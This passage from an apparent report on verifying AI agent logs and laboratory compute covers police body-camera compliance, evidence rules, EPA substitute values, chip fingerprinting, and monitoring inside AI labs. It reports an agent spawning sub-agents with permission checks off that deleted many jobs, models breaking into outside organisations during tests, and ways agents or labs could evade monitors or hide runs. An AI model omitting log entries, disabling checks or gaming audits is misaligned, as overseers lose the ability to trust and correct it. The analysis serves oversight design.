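| Left cameras off when required, but chose when to record on camera shifts | 3 | 71% higher |
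| Used their own discretion on both kinds of shift | 4 | No difference |

Ariel and colleagues conclude that cameras can reduce force if officers have little choice about recording. They are less sure why force rose at three sites. Officers may have switched on their cameras when an encounter was already turning violent, and this may have made the other person more aggressive.

The researchers assigned shifts at random, but they did not assign departments to follow or ignore the protocol, so departments that gave officers discretion may have differed in other ways. Two of the three sites that followed the protocol had only 22 and 23 frontline officers.

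Another problem is that officers reported their own use of force. Ariel and colleagues assume that officers underreported force equally on shifts with and without cameras. But an officer who knows that a video exists may report a shove they would otherwise leave out, which would make force appear to rise on camera shifts. The experiments are good evidence that discretion matters, but the 71% figure is too uncertain to apply elsewhere.

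To detect violations, the researchers used data the cameras collected automatically. They counted a camera shift with no footage as a violation, because an officer almost always meets somebody during a shift. This test would miss an officer who recorded nine encounters but did not record the tenth.

### How often officers record

Later studies have found very different recording rates, partly because they count different things. Peterson and Lawrence (2024) examined more than a million events involving Milwaukee officers and found that officers activated their cameras in 41.5% of calls for service and 44.1% of activities they started themselves. Some of these events may not have required a recording.

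The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's Oversight of the Body-Worn Camera Program* (2025) reports that the police could not find footage for 36% of a sample of over 12,000 calls. Reviewers checked the timing of recordings in almost 8,000 instances and found that officers had started late or stopped early in 18% of them. The Comptroller recommended that future samples exclude calls officers need not record, so the 36% probably overstates the rate of violations.

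Rates can differ greatly even within a city. In Philadelphia's 24th District, the Citizens Police Oversight Commission (2025) found video for 64 of the 73 vehicle stops that should have had it, or 88%. Its audit of the 22nd District was small, with 33 videos, and covered other kinds of incident. Missing footage there was most common for visits to premises, where video could matter a lot because they include domestic incidents and reports of an armed person.

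Activation rates also vary between officers. *Activation of Body-Worn Cameras* followed 40 officers in Anaheim, California, during their first six months with cameras in 2015, and their average activation rates ranged from 0% to 72%. Gaps occur even when officers use serious force. In a review of 53 such cases, 22% of officers activated their cameras late or not at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *22% of LAPD officers failed to promptly activate body cameras* (2021).

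These rates don't measure motive. An officer may forget to press the button, have no time to press it, or choose not to in order to avoid creating evidence, and the video is missing in each case.

### Triggers, buffers and dispatch records

Police departments have tried three remedies, which fail in different circumstances.

An automatic trigger starts the camera when other equipment sends a signal. New York's cameras start when an officer activates a Taser. Atlanta's start in response to a drawn firearm, or to emergency lights or sirens within 30 feet, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta police are better at using body cameras but not always* (2025). For these events, write authority passes from the officer to whoever chose the triggers.

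*Atlanta Police Department Body-Worn Cameras Follow-Up* (Atlanta City Auditor's Office, 2025) found video for 88% of dispatched calls, up from 33% in the office's 2018 audit. The automatic triggers do not explain the whole increase, because the city also extended cameras to every zone in the same period. Officers started and stopped the camera properly in only 79% of the sampled videos. The triggers also miss encounters that involve no gun or siren, such as an improper search of someone's pockets.

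In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use body cameras that activate automatically. GAO's *Federal Law Enforcement* argues that automatic activation would give better assurance that officers record when policy requires it. WGAU's *ICE rejects suggestion that its officers wear body cameras that automatically activate* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security rejected the recommendation because automatic cameras might record informants or victims without authorization.

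The privacy concern is real, since New York bans such recordings for the same reason. But GAO had recommended triggers mainly for unplanned incidents involving force, which are unrelated to sensitive operations. A trigger linked to a drawn weapon would seldom start a camera during an interview with a victim. If it did, the department could restrict access to the video, but it can't recover footage of a shooting that no camera recorded.

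A buffer helps when an officer starts recording late. While switched on, a New York body camera continuously records silent video and keeps the latest 60 seconds. When the officer presses the button, the camera saves that minute as the start of the recording. If the officer never presses it, the camera saves no video. If the officer restarts recording 15 seconds after stopping, the buffer contains only those 15 seconds.

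Buffering also requires the camera to be on. In Philadelphia's 15th District, the Citizens Police Oversight Commission (2026) found that a number of officers had patrolled with their cameras completely off before an incident. A harness could buffer detailed records in a similar way and save them when the agent calls a sensitive tool, but it would have the same weakness if the agent could switch the buffer off.

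The third remedy is to reconcile the videos with dispatch records, which show where the police sent each officer. For March 2021, police in the Australian state of Victoria had 228,144 camera records and 228,321 records of dispatched jobs. Those totals are almost equal, but one job can produce several videos or none. The Victorian Auditor-General's *Managing Body-Worn Cameras* (2022) therefore describes a check of individual officers and jobs. The auditors removed jobs that didn't need a recording, took a random sample of 140 from the rest, and looked for a video from each of the 308 officer attendances at those jobs.

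Victoria Police officers failed to record as required in 16.4% of cases (95% confidence interval 12.2 to 21.8%). For 9.9% of the jobs, no attending officer recorded anything. iTnews' *Victoria Police not always activating body-cams where required* reports that the police did not know this because they did not consistently measure compliance. Their dashboard showed whether officers had categorized their videos but not whether every required video existed.

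Dispatch records are a useful second account because a call taker usually creates the job before the officer arrives. They don't cover a stop that an officer starts alone and never reports. Officers in Victoria also add details to the job records, so the two accounts aren't fully independent.

### What courts make of a gap

Reviewers can disagree about what a gap in the record means. In Suffolk County, New York, police investigators judged some complaints unsubstantiated because video or sound was missing. Newsday reports that the county's Human Rights Commission could not agree with those findings. The commission had reviewed 268 cases and found 83 incidents in which officers failed to activate their cameras.

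Under the investigators' approach, officers benefited from not recording, because a video might have supported the complaint. The investigators have since agreed to treat the failure to record as a separate allegation, so an officer can face discipline for not recording even if nobody knows what the video would have shown. Compliance remains poor. *Suffolk officers fail to comply with body camera policies in increasing numbers* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports violations of the camera rules in more than half of the investigations the commission reviewed.

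Rule 803(6) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party use a business record as evidence without calling the person who wrote it. Someone with knowledge must have supplied the information at or near the time of the event it describes, and the business must keep such records as a regular practice. The other side can have the record excluded by showing that its source or the way it was prepared makes it untrustworthy.

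The rule rests on the idea that a business needs accurate records for its own work. That reasoning is weaker when a record mainly serves to defend its author. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railroad wanted to use a statement its train driver gave two days after an accident at a crossing. The Supreme Court rejected it under an earlier version of the rule because such reports were mainly useful for lawsuits, not for running trains.

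Rule 803(7) allows a party to use the absence of an entry as evidence that something did not happen, as long as the business regularly recorded events of that kind. An operator could therefore offer the email agent's log, with its three entries, as evidence that the agent sent no fourth email. The other side would have the burden of showing that the log is untrustworthy, and without a second record such as the mail gateway's, it might have no evidence of that.

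Both rules are exceptions to the ban on hearsay, which concerns statements by people. Federal courts have often held that output that a machine produces automatically is not hearsay, so some agent logs may not need these exceptions. The party offering such a log would still need evidence that it is authentic, such as evidence that the system produces accurate results.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic information that a party has lost. A court can act only if the party should have preserved the information for a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and can't restore or replace it. What the court may do next depends on the circumstances:

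- If the loss harms the other side's case, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm.
- If the party intended to deprive the other side of the information, the court may presume that it was unfavourable. It may also tell the jury to presume this, or decide the whole case against that party.

An adverse inference is the presumption that missing evidence was unfavourable. The committee that drafted the current rule limited this inference to intentional losses because careless people lose helpful as well as harmful evidence. The firm that lost an hour of its authorization server's log while moving storage would therefore probably face only the milder measures, if any.

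Rule 37(e) applies to information that a party has lost, so it doesn't cover an entry that an agent never wrote. An operator may face an adverse inference if it deletes an entry after a customer sues, but might not if its agent omitted the entry from the start. A separate legal duty to keep the record could change that result, but Rule 37(e) doesn't create one.

Under a 2020 Colorado law, if a police officer fails to activate a body camera when required, a court or investigator may infer that the missing footage would have shown misconduct. The inference doesn't apply in criminal proceedings against the officer. It also doesn't apply if the camera malfunctioned and the officer didn't know or couldn't fix it, as long as the department's records show that the officer checked the camera at the start of the shift.

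### When silence is bad news

Economists have studied the same question for sellers who know more about a product than their customers do. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered sellers who can stay silent but can't lie. They showed that such a seller may end up disclosing even unfavourable information if customers know that the seller has it.

Suppose an operator has a reliable record of how well its agent followed the rules, with a score that is equally likely to be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100. The operator wants the auditor to believe that the score is high. If the auditor assumed that silent operators had an average score of 50, operators with 75 or 100 would show their records. The silent operators would then be those with 0, 25 or 50, whose average is 25, so an operator with 50 would show its record too. That would leave those with 0 or 25, whose average is 12.5,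 so an operator with 25 would also disclose. Only operators with 0 would have no reason to disclose, so the auditor can treat silence as a score of 0.

This reasoning fails if the record might not exist. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that people with bad news can then hide among those who have nothing to disclose. Let q be the chance that an innocent fault prevented any record, regardless of how well the agent behaved. The auditor can't tell a fault from a refusal, so the fair estimate for a silent operator is an average of the two groups:

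v = (50q + (1 − q)T/5) ÷ (q + (1 − q)n/5)

Here n is the number of scores that operators withhold, and T is the sum of those scores. An operator shows its record only if its score is above v. If q is 0.5 and operators withhold scores of 0 and 25, v is 27.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 39. This result is stable because withholding benefits an operator with a score of 25 but not one with a score of 50.

| Chance of an innocent fault (q) | Scores that operators withhold | Auditor's estimate for a silent operator | Share of silent operators with an innocent fault |
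|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 and 25 | 39 | 71% |
| 10% | 0 | 18 | 36% |
| 1% | 0 | 2 | 5% |
| 0% | None, or only 0 | 0 | None |

The more reliable the recorder, the more strongly a missing record suggests a violation. Colorado's requirement to check the camera strengthens that inference by ruling out some innocent explanations in advance. Gap markers and heartbeats could do the same for an agent's log by showing when the recorder had failed and when it was working.

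The table also shows that the auditor underestimates honest operators who have an innocent fault. Their true scores average 50, but the auditor estimates 18 when q is 10%. Although that estimate is right on average across all silent operators, it is unfair to more than a third of them. This is a good reason for courts to require some evidence of intent before deciding a whole case on a missing file.

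The theory also depends on the auditor noticing that information was withheld. An auditor can see when an operator refuses to hand over a log, but nobody could have noticed the email agent's missing entry without the mail gateway's log.

People may not be suspicious enough even when they notice that a record is missing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested in laboratory experiments whether people treat withheld information as bad news. Participants with poor scores often hid them, and those who had to guess the hidden scores guessed too high. A rule that sets in advance how a missing record will be treated doesn't depend on the reader's suspicion.

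### Missing readings at US power plants

US power plants have worked under such a rule since the 1990s. A federal trading programme requires many plants to hold one allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emit. Monitors in the chimneys measure the gas. If an hour without a reading counted as zero emissions, a broken monitor would save the plant money, so the Environmental Protection Agency's regulation, 40 CFR Part 75, requires a substitute value for each gap.

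The value depends on how reliable the monitor has been:

availability = 100 × hours with a valid reading ÷ hours the plant unit operated

The calculation normally covers the latest 8,760 operating hours, a full year of continuous operation. As availability falls, the substitute values become less favourable to the plant. The example below applies Part 75's method for sulphur dioxide to invented numbers. The readings just before and after the gap average 210 parts per million. Over the previous 720 valid hours, the 90th percentile was 300, the 95th was 350 and the highest reading was 600. The plant's maximum potential concentration is 2,000.

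| Monitor availability | Value for a short gap | Value for a longer gap | Example: 30-hour gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the readings before and after, for up to 24 hours | That average or the 90th percentile, whichever is higher | 300 |
| 90% to just under 95% | Average of the readings before and after, for up to 8 hours | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher | 350 |
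| 80% to just under 90% | Highest of the previous 720 readings | The same | 600 |
| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | The same | 2,000 |

For the same gas flow, the plant with the least reliable monitor needs almost seven times as many allowances for the 30 hours as the plant with the most reliable one. Nobody has to prove that the operator broke the monitor on purpose. An honest operator also pays, but can avoid most of the cost by repairing the monitor quickly or installing a backup.

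The rule is lenient towards short gaps at reliable plants. A unit that runs all year can lack valid readings for 438 hours and still have 95% availability. An operator who could choose when the monitor failed might pick the dirtiest hours and replace their readings with the average from cleaner hours.

Part 75 limits this by requiring a second kind of record. A plant with equipment that removes sulphur dioxide can use the more favourable values only for hours when its records show the equipment was working properly. Otherwise it generally has to report the maximum potential concentration. The operator must also test the monitor every day with gas of a known concentration, so a monitor that keeps running but gives false readings is likely to fail a test.

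### A similar rule for agent logs

To use this approach for agents, an auditor would need a count of actions or operating time from outside the agent's log, which the action coverage rate also requires. A power plant can't easily hide its operating hours, because it delivers electricity to the grid. Measured against an outside count of actions, the log in the opening example would have an availability of 97.6%.

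Even 97.6% would qualify for the most lenient treatment under Part 75, although the missing action was deleting the backups. Averaging works for a chimney because one hour's emissions usually resemble the next hour's. An agent can read 40 files and then delete a database, so the entries on either side of a gap provide little information about what is missing. The lenient values would be suitable only for periods when the agent had no access to consequential tools.

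For other gaps, the rule could assume the worst that the agent's permissions allowed. Suppose an agent can make 20 refunds an hour of up to 450 dollars each. An hour without records would count as 9,000 dollars in refunds unless the payment company's records showed a smaller amount. The operator could reduce this figure by lowering the agent's refund limits, which would also reduce the damage the agent could do. If the agent could delete backups, the rule could treat them as deleted until someone checked that they still existed.

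Someone would also have to attach a penalty to the substitute value. Power plants pay through the allowances they must hold. For agents, a customer's contract could require compensation, an insurer could raise its premium, or the operator could automatically withdraw the agent's access to sensitive tools. Withdrawing access would restrain the agent, but an operator that wanted the gap could restore access.

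Finally, the recorder would need regular tests like the daily ones at power plants. An auditor could have the agent's tools carry out harmless actions at unannounced times and check that each one appeared in the log. This could reveal a broken recorder or a type of action it never logs. It would work less well against an agent that could recognize the test actions, because the agent could record those and keep omitting others.

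## Accounting for a laboratory's computing hardware

The rule for missing readings at power plants works because someone outside the plant can find out how many hours it ran. An AI laboratory's computing hardware can provide a similar count. Training or running a model takes specialized chips, electricity and time, and an inspector can measure all three without knowing what the laboratory used them for. A laboratory that leaves out a training run therefore still has to explain what its chips were doing during those weeks, whereas an agent can leave an email out of its log without the other entries showing that it is missing.

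### A balance of chip-hours

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips and an inspector examines its records for a 30-day month. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, so the month has 10,000 chips × 720 hours = 7.2 million chip-hours. The laboratory's logs account for 6.9 million of these, leaving 300,000, or about 4%, with no record.

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the missing hours could have supplied this much work:

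300,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4.3 × 10²³ operations

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, lists about 3.1 × 10²³ operations for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A 4% gap at this laboratory could therefore hide a training run of that size, although today's leading models take far more operations to train.

Much of the missing time may have an innocent explanation, because chips break down, wait for data and sit idle between jobs. If they were idle 3% of the time, that explains 216,000 chip-hours and leaves 84,000 unexplained, enough for about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. But the laboratory also writes the entries for idle time, and it could hide a job by listing the rack of servers that ran it as broken. The inspector needs an outside measurement to confirm that those chips were idle.

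Small measurement errors also add up. If the inspector can measure chip time only to within 1%, a laboratory that knows this can use 72,000 chip-hours a month without causing a suspicious gap. Over a year, that provides about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice the number Shavit lists for Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 language model. For a company with a million chips, a 1% error is as large as this laboratory's entire stock of chips.

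A laboratory can also close the gap by overstating the hours its reported jobs took. If it reports 1.3 million chip-hours for a job that took 1 million, it can hide 300,000 chip-hours of unreported use. The inspector therefore has to check the size of each entry as well as the total.

Chips that the inspector doesn't know about cause no gap. Another 1,000 chips at a secret site would provide 720,000 chip-hours a month, more than twice the gap in the example, and the accounts for the known 10,000 chips could still balance perfectly.

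### Fingerprints of a model's weights

Shavit's paper is the founding proposal for checking such records by inspecting chips. It considers a government or international body that wants to know whether a developer has done a large training run that breaks agreed rules. It assumes the developer may cheat, but only if it can still appear to comply.

The proposal relies on a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds part of the weights, and that part changes at every step of training. The values on a chip at a given moment can therefore serve as a fingerprint of the training that produced them. The system would work as follows:

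1. At a random moment, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, briefly stops the chip.
2. The firmware copies the weights in the chip's memory to the developer's storage and computes a hash of them.
3. It saves the hash on the chip, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
4. For each hash, the developer supplies a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in order and copies of the weights from different stages. At first the inspectors receive only hashes of the transcript.
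5. The inspectors choose chips at random and check their serial numbers, their stored hashes and whether anyone has tampered with them.
6. On a set of computers that both sides trust, they test whether the transcript would have produced the weights with that hash.

The chip must hash the model weights at random times, because a developer who knew the timing could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. If the chip sends its hash to a server, it can't resume work until the server acknowledges receipt, so the hardware enforces a record-first rule. Storing the hash on the chip avoids depending on a server and suits a data centre with no outside connection.

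The developer owns the chip but could not write the fingerprint, because the chip would accept only firmware signed by the chipmaker, and the chipmaker would sign only versions that keep the log. Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. The arrangement fails if the chipmaker secretly helps the developer, which Shavit considers a particular concern when governments check each other.

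A developer with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its protections. Shavit answers that most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector could see afterwards, especially if it has tamper-evident packaging. The developer can't tell which chips the inspectors will choose, so it would have to hide the damage on every chip that took part.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip with evidence of the forbidden run. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen chip has such evidence. Shavit's formula for s, the number of chips to check in each round of inspections, is then:

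q = (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))

s ≥ (log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)) × (Tₘ ÷ T)

Here H is the number of operations above which the rules apply, a is the number of operations a chip can perform in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips the developer owns. Each chip saves f fingerprints a day on average, Tₘ is the number of days between rounds, and p is the desired chance of catching the run.

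A developer with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need at least 3,800 of them, or 3.8%, running at full speed to reach a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95% of those 3,800 will have saved at least one by the end of the run. So q is about 3.6%, and a 90% chance of detection requires 63 inspections every 30 days. That is roughly 770 a year, in line with the 771 in Shavit's table.

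Using fewer chips for longer hardly helps the developer avoid detection, because each chip then goes through more rounds of inspection. Splitting a run among several companies helps more, because each contributes only a small share of its chips. To counter this, inspectors would have to treat all the companies' chips as one pool.

The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold. A fingerprint from the first 10²⁵ operations doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped training there. Smaller runs are also much harder to catch. For a threshold the size of GPT-3's training run, inspectors would have to check 24,300 of the same 100,000 chips each year.

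Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips worldwide for runs of 10²⁵ operations, assuming each chip is three times as fast as an H100 and an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

All these numbers depend on C being right. If the developer trained on 3,800 chips that weren't on the inspectors' list, checking every listed chip would find nothing. Shavit therefore proposes an international directory of chips and their owners, starting at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips at 14 nanometres or finer, the technology needed for efficient training. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through packaging and sale, and if one went missing, its last known holder would be responsible.

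### Testing the training transcript

The developer writes the transcript and so could describe a permitted run that never took place. The fingerprint limits this because the training described in the transcript has to produce the weights that the chip recorded. Checking that by repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original training.

An earlier technique called proof-of-learning suggests repeating only a few segments. Inspectors start from a stored copy of the weights, Wᵢ, repeat the next k training steps with the listed data, and compare their result W′ᵢ₊ₖ with the developer's:

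‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

Small hardware differences accumulate, so the two results won't match exactly, and ε allows for some error. Researchers have found ways to forge transcripts that pass the original test. Shavit's problem is harder because the developer knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on training.

One defense is to have a chip log a hash of the developer's training settings and data before training starts, which commits the developer to them. The developer doesn't yet know which weights the chips will record, so it can't choose false data that would lead to them. But the method doesn't easily extend to forms of reinforcement learning in which the model generates its training data as it goes. This gap is serious because developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to train agents.

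*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "proof-of-training-data" as any procedure for convincing an inspector which data produced a model. In one of the paper's methods, the developer must commit in advance to the random seed, the starting value for the random choices in training, and so cannot try different seeds until a false training transcript fits.

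Another method relies on a model's tendency to do unusually well, temporarily, on examples it has just seen. If the transcript lists a document in the latest batch but the model is no better at predicting it than before, the model probably didn't train on it. In experiments, the methods caught a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack on proof-of-learning.

An inspector can use the overfitting test to check a document on the developer's list or one they already suspect, but not to find omitted documents they don't suspect. Repeating a training segment could still reveal that something is missing, because the listed data alone should lead to different weights, though a few omitted documents might change the result by less than ε.

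### Network taps, power meters and repeated work

More recent proposals add recorders outside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes tamper-evident network taps, which copy data passing through a cable. The taps would record random samples of all data entering or leaving each AI chip or server. Inspectors could then rerun individual pieces of computation and compare the results with the recorded output. Tapping each chip's connections would be very difficult. Taps further out are easier to install but capture less. The method also depends on limiting how much data can travel by other routes.

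*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the traffic in and out of a data centre. This is a form of reconciliation in which a gateway device is the second writer. The gateway hashes and timestamps the traffic, and the developer must later show that its declared jobs account for what was hashed. The inspector doesn't have to read the traffic as it passes, and the developer can't secretly omit a job that produced traffic.

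The proposal is less convincing for a job whose data is already in the building, because that job might send almost nothing before someone carries the result out, perhaps on a disk. The proposal also does not establish whether the declared jobs obey the rules.

Electricity use provides a cruder check. Suppose each of the 10,000 chips in the balance draws 700 watts when working and 100 watts when idle. If the unexplained 300,000 chip-hours were idle, the chips would use 4.86 million kilowatt-hours in the month. If all the chips were working, they would use 5.04 million, nearly 4% more. A meter accurate to 1% could detect the difference if it measured the chips separately from the cooling system.

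Power use varies with the type of work. A laboratory could run its declared jobs more slowly to save electricity for a hidden one. A power meter also can't identify the job, so an inspector who finds that supposedly idle chips were busy still doesn't know whether they were training a model or answering customers' questions.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how to ban large training runs without shutting down other uses of AI chips. It suggests repeating part of the declared work and classifying jobs from general measurements of a chip's activity. It also mentions FlexHEGs (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a proposal to add a tamper-resistant component to the chip's package to check the chip's work against agreed rules. Such a component could in principle refuse a forbidden job as well as record it.

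| Method | Who writes the record | What would expose an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Chip directory | Factories, sellers and owners | A chip that left the factory but has no known owner |
| Weight fingerprint | Firmware that the chipmaker controls | A fingerprint with no matching transcript, or signs of tampering |
| Training transcript | The developer | Listed data and settings that don't lead to the recorded weights |
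| Built-in guarantee | A secure component beside the chip | A missing report or a broken seal |
| Network tap | A device that the inspector trusts | Traffic that no declared job explains |
| Power meter | The electricity company or the inspector | More electricity than the declared jobs need |
| Repeated work | The inspector, using the developer's inputs | A different result, or a job that needs fewer chip-hours than the developer reported |

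The methods partly cover each other's weaknesses. A power meter can reveal that supposedly idle chips were busy, and repeating a sample of work can reveal a padded entry. Only the directory helps with chips at a secret site, and it works only if it has included every chip from the start.

### What laboratories record about their own agents

These systems are mostly proposals. In 2026, the records of what AI agents do inside laboratories come from the laboratories themselves. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors its staff's use of its models. According to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), other models review this traffic afterwards, at rates that depend on its type.

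| Internal traffic | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent harnesses | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

For the top two rows, the monitor reads only the model's output, not the request that led to it. After another automated stage removes false alarms, researchers read about 50 cases a week.

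These percentages describe review, not recording. A transcript that no monitor has read may still be in storage, where an investigator can find it later, so the low rates matter most for catching problems early. If the 0.2% sample picks calls independently, the formula given earlier for a partial second writer applies, and there is an 82% chance that none of 100 harmful calls would be reviewed.

According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but acknowledges that it can't confirm this because there is no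 monitoring record.

This resembles the missing deletion in the opening example, except that the operator had left a whole user out of the log. A chip-hour balance might have shown that unlogged agents were running, but not what they deleted.

From May 2025 to April 2026, another setting let traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback contractors bypass the filter that blocks dangerous biological requests. The setting also stopped the system from logging what the filter would have flagged, so the log contained no warnings. Anthropic still had transcripts, which served as the second record, although it had written both records itself. A later review of the transcripts found no evidence of concerning misuse.

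A company can also have the right transcripts and fail to search them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during security tests. The company found three break-ins at other organisations and disclosed them in July. In August, staff were assembling transcripts requested by METR, an outside organisation, when they noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. METR had not yet read any of the requested transcripts. Staff then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other break-ins of similar severity.

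Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Some use is still unmonitored, and an outside reader can't tell how much.

Outsiders have estimated that share at OpenAI. From July 21 to August 11, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research examined the company's code and documents and interviewed about a dozen staff, as Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, reports their estimates that between 75% and 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, as was 99.2% of traffic from the company's internal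 Codex coding agents.

From May to July, the monitor skipped the steps in which an agent condenses its memory to make room for more work. This left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored, so the monitor read about 89% of Codex traffic rather than 99%. OpenAI's staff had already noticed the gap, and they fixed it during the visit. The company says it has also patched the other flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

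The range from 75% to 94% is wide for people who could read the source code, which suggests that nobody had a reliable total for the agents' traffic. Hardware records could help, because a model can't produce text without using a chip. If the laboratory measured how many chip-hours its models used and compared them with the monitored traffic, it could estimate the unmonitored traffic without finding every route an agent might take.

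### What METR could check

For its METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*-style access, METR depends on each company's cooperation.

In that pilot exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about how they monitor their own use of AI agents. METR had no independent record to compare it with.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) drew on even less information. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because its models' abilities were limited.

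After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have had too favourable a picture, even if every sentence in it was true. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic withheld some details to keep specific weaknesses out of search engines and training data. A model that learned about those weaknesses could exploit them. The reviewers also couldn't trace the internal report back to the logs, so they had no way to find an incident that Anthropic had missed or left out.

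Access improved soon afterwards. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. The company also gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Like a set of gap markers, the table shows readers that evidence is missing and roughly what it concerns, though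 they can't check it.

Staff with this much access can look for missing transcripts, which the reviewers of the risk report could not, but they still search records that Anthropic's systems wrote. If an employee's agents run without logging, even an on-site evaluator has no transcript to find. A count of chip-hours from a meter outside the company's control would at least give the evaluator a reason to ask what had been run.

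### Secrecy, cost and uncounted chips

Laboratories have good reasons not to show inspectors their full training transcripts, which contain the data, methods and weights that a competitor would most want. Shavit's design keeps the transcripts on the jointly trusted computers, which have no outside connection, and gives inspectors only hashes and the results of agreed tests. Both sides then have to trust those computers, and keeping them compatible with every developer's hardware could be difficult.

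Hashes are less useful for judging an agent's conduct. Inspectors can decide in advance to test how many operations a training run took, but an investigator who wants to know why an agent deleted some jobs has to read the transcript. The compromise available now, as in METR's redacted assessment, is that a few outsiders read the evidence and the public has to rely on their judgement.

Pausing chips, storing transcripts and repeating work all add overhead. A single copy of a large model's weights can take up terabytes, and the developer has to keep many copies until the inspectors finish. Shavit expects the overhead to grow in proportion to the amount of computing. Developers would accept an extra 1% much more readily than 20%, and very strict rules might make countries less willing to join an agreement. Random sampling and initial tests that need little computing could keep the overhead down,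 with full checks only where something looks wrong.

Uncounted chips are a harder problem. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find them all. Shavit's scheme would also have to exempt some chips for education, small research projects and work such as climate modelling, because there is no simple way to tell whether a chip is training a model. The guarantee would then cover only the chips the developer allows inspectors to monitor.

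*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that progress in distributed training may let developers combine many small sites. An inspection agency that ignored data centres too small for a large run could therefore miss a forbidden model trained across many of them.

Even with every chip in the count, the balance reveals large training runs much better than individual actions. An unlogged agent that kept one of the 10,000 chips busy for the whole month would use 720 chip-hours, or 0.01% of the total, far below any realistic measurement error. The agent might need only a few seconds of that time to delete a company's backups. Someone can also copy a model's weights to a computer outside the laboratory and run the model there, where the laboratory's meters would not register the work.

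## Who must write the log under the EU AI Act and draft internet standards

A chip meter or network tap outside an AI company's control would give inspectors a second record, but the company has little reason to accept one unless a rule requires it. Most existing and proposed rules on AI logs require a log to exist, but few specify who must write it, and almost none require a writer that the operator doesn't control.

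### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and education. Suppose a software company sells an agent that screens job applications, and an employer uses it. The Act calls the software company the provider and the employer the deployer. Three provisions divide the work between them:

- Article 12 requires that the system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These include events relevant to identifying risks and to monitoring the system in use.
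- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs that the system generates, as far as they are under its control.
- Article 26(6) gives the deployer the same duty for logs under its control.

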